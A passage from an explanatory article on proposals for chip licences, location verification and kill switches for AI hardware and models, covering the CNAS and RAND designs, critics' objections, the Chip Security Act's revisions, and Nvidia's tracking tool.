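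Suppose, for illustration, that a licence covers 10²¹ operations. An H100 running at 30% of its top speed would use that up in about 39 days. At half that usage, the licence would last about 78 days, and a chip in storage would use none of it. An owner would gain nothing by setting back the chip's clock, because the licence doesn't depend on the date. But a thief who used a stolen chip sparingly could keep using it for a long time.

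As in the paper's scheme, a cryptographic signature would stop owners from forging licences. The design also has to stop them from reusing genuine ones. Each licence would name a single chip, so it couldn't unlock others. It would also carry a serial number, and the chip would reject any licence with a lower number than the last one it had used.

The second design is the CNAS plan that WIRED covered before the nineteen authors published their paper. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was valid and up to date and the chip had a current licence, where the rules required one. Owners would therefore have to install security fixes. A regulator or manufacturer could refuse to renew the licence if the owner had obtained the chip illegally or refused a legally required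 check.

CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make this secure enough. In the meantime, a firmware update could add an early version to exported chips.

Similar technology is already in commercial use. iPhones use on-chip security to block unauthorised apps, and Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. These examples make the basic mechanism plausible, but Apple and Intel mostly deal with ordinary customers. CNAS acknowledges that commercial versions typically aren't built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and a smuggler's customer might well be one.

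### Would customers accept it?

In March 2024, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, criticized both designs in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI*. He argues that the feature would make American chips more expensive without making them more useful to customers, so foreign competitors would gain sales and American chipmakers would have less money for research. He also doubts that export controls will hold back China, which has a stock of chips and is developing its own supply.

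Castro's other main objection is that users at home and abroad would worry that the US government could shut down their computing clusters. Even close allies might refuse to accept this. He also sees a double standard, since the Biden administration had itself raised concerns that China might remotely disable connected cars on American roads and cranes in American ports.

He is much less worried about RAND's other proposal, a limit on networking between chips, which wouldn't let anyone turn off a customer's computers after a sale.

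CNAS had anticipated the argument about cost two months earlier. Its report says that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the necessary features. It also suggests, as Sastry and colleagues later did, that governments could loosen export controls if chips enforced the rules themselves, so chipmakers might gain sales overall. Companies that built the features might get a promise that controls wouldn't spread to new places. In December, CNAS (2024) proposed that the Commerce Department define a set of security features that would exempt exported hardware from new restrictions.

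Whether this would pay off for chipmakers depends on how much the government trusts the mechanism. O'Gara and colleagues think governments might need extremely high confidence in it before rolling back existing controls, but that avoiding new controls is more feasible. A company would also be spending money now for a promise that a later administration could withdraw.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) gave the most direct reply on trust. It calls for a design that outsiders can inspect and that countries control jointly, so that no government has to trust another's word. This would also largely remove the double standard, because the United States would be subject to the same arrangement as everyone else. But the design suits international agreements much better than American export controls, because a government that wants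 to stop China from using American chips has little reason to give China a say over the switch.

### What engineers still can't do

O'Gara and colleagues based their survey on an August 2024 workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They describe research on licensing for AI chips as "nascent". The cryptography is fairly well understood, and computers already use a related feature, Secure Boot, which prevents a machine from starting if its firmware lacks a valid signature.

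Protecting the chip from its owner is much harder. Much chip security protects a user's secrets from outsiders, but here the user might be the attacker, with physical possession of the chip and plenty of time. The owner could tamper with the meter so that it undercounts, or bypass the circuit that slows the chip down. Cutting the power might also create an opportunity to interfere. According to the survey, it is unclear how far existing Secure Boot technology would resist such attacks.

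One possible defence is a chip that disables itself or erases data when it detects tampering. It could also be triggered by false alarms, which matter more as clusters grow. If each chip in a cluster of 100,000 wrongly locked itself once every ten years, the operator would lose about 27 chips a day. Sealed enclosures would also make ordinary faults harder to repair.

Because the stock of chips without such a mechanism keeps growing, O'Gara and colleagues favour methods that could work on existing chips over those that need a new design. The fastest off-switch to deploy would probably be a firmware update that uses the security hardware already on the chip, but a sophisticated attacker might defeat it by breaking one component. In 2025, researchers proposed instead building thousands of small security blocks into each future chip. Each block would separately check for authorisation and stop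 essential operations if it was missing. This should be much harder to defeat, but it could not be added to existing chips.

Developers are getting better at training a model across several distant clusters, which makes it harder to control a training run by limiting how many chips can connect in one place. Licensing should still work because a licence applies to each chip separately.

The survey leaves open how much computation each licence should cover and who should issue it. The authors see the second as mainly a policy question, though they suggest that engineers could design licences that need approval from several parties.

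### How Congress dropped the off switch

In 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters that he would introduce a bill directing regulators to write rules for checking that chips were where their export licences allowed and for preventing unlicensed chips from starting up. Wccftech's *The US Could Tackle NVIDIA AI Chip Smuggling To China* used "kill switch" in its headline, which was a reasonable name for preventing chips from starting up but not for checking their location.

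The bill that followed was much weaker on disabling chips. Republican Bill Huizenga introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 May 2025, with Foster and six other members as co-sponsors. It would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. It didn't require anyone to disable a chip, but it left a way to add this later. The original House text required the Commerce Secretary to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Any method the Secretary judged appropriate would have become compulsory within two years of the study.

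The bill has since become more cautious. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* page. In June, Huizenga offered another version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). This text no longer mentions modifying how smuggled chips work. It also states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.

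This seems to fall short of a ban. The clause limits what the law would require the Secretary to do, and another clause leaves the Secretary's existing powers over exports unchanged. The June text still lets the Secretary study any appropriate way of preventing unauthorised use. But a Secretary who tried to require an off switch under this law would find it hard to argue that Congress had intended it.

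Exported chips might not need a new technical feature. Under the June text, the Secretary could accept periodic inspections or regular statements from a reliable company that it still has all its chips. A third option is "ping-based" location verification, in which servers at known locations send the chip a message and time its reply.

The timing works because signals take longer to travel further. Light covers about 200,000 kilometres a second in fibre-optic cable. If a chip is supposed to be in Singapore but is really in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, its reply over a cable will reach a server in Singapore at least 38 milliseconds after the server sends its request. The owner can delay a reply, but that only makes the chip look further away. A private line can remove detours, but no signal can travel faster than light. Using several servers narrows down the location.

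The method fails if the owner can extract the chip's secret key, because another device in Singapore could then answer in its place. Keeping a key hidden from the chip's owner is also one of the main problems with chip licences. However, a failed location check would alert the authorities but wouldn't shut down a data centre, so false alarms would do much less harm. An attacker who took over the servers also couldn't use them to turn off anyone's chips.

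The June text follows some of the paper's guardrails. It would exempt chips that aren't designed or marketed for AI data centres, such as those in consumer hardware, and chips in the United States. It also partly addresses Castro's concern about sales, since the Secretary could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

Supporters of tighter controls think the bill has become too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version gives the government a year to require the mechanisms, double the original limit. Stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until about four years after the law passes. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also notes that "periodic" inspections needn't be surprise inspections, so a company could move anything it wanted to hide before the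 inspectors arrived. The June version also weakens the reporting duty. The committee's text required companies to report when a check failed to confirm that a chip hadn't been diverted, while Huizenga's amendment only says that the final rule "may" include this requirement.

By November, negotiators were considering the bill for the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence law. Rehman expected the final text in December.

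### What the chipmakers said, and what China suspected

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia was more positive in private. He recalled its representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this" during technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account.

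Nvidia's products give Foster's account some support. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes the location feature as optional software. A year later Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some customers. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that "neocloud" providers outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI chips, will have to use it to verify their chips' identity and location for government audits.

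Location checks on cooperative customers are therefore feasible enough for Nvidia to insist on them. The trade group could still be right about harder cases, since a smuggler won't willingly install tracking software or leave it intact. But if a chip stopped reporting, an auditor would have a reason to ask where it was.

In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator met with Nvidia about "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely.

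The regulator may have had the American debate in mind. Foster had told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. But that technology isn't a working off switch. If Nvidia could already stop smuggled chips from starting up, Foster wouldn't have needed a law for that.

The episode partly supports Castro's warning about distrust. Beijing is a rival that wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had its own reasons to publicise the accusation. Its reaction is therefore weak evidence of how an ally would respond. Still, the suspicion arose before any law required a chip to report its location, let alone shut down.

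Foster still wants to require licences. He told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and someone would verify the licence before the chip could connect. This would bring Congress back much closer to the RAND and CNAS designs.

### Shutting down a model

In July 2026, members of both parties proposed a bill to create kill switches for AI models rather than chips. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reports for Tom's Hardware that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model throttled or shut down completely. It covers models that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. It exempts incidents during red-teaming, when testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

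This is much closer to HotHardware's 2024 description of regulators shutting down an AI that misbehaves. A company could carry out such an order by stopping the model on its own servers, and could then use the same chips for something else. A regulator could withhold a chip licence without the owner's cooperation, but that would stop everything running on those chips, including harmless work.

The two approaches would also fail in different situations. An order backed by fines has little force against a foreign company that ignores American law or a smuggler nobody can find, but a chip licence might still work against them. Neither approach would fully recall a model that people had already downloaded.
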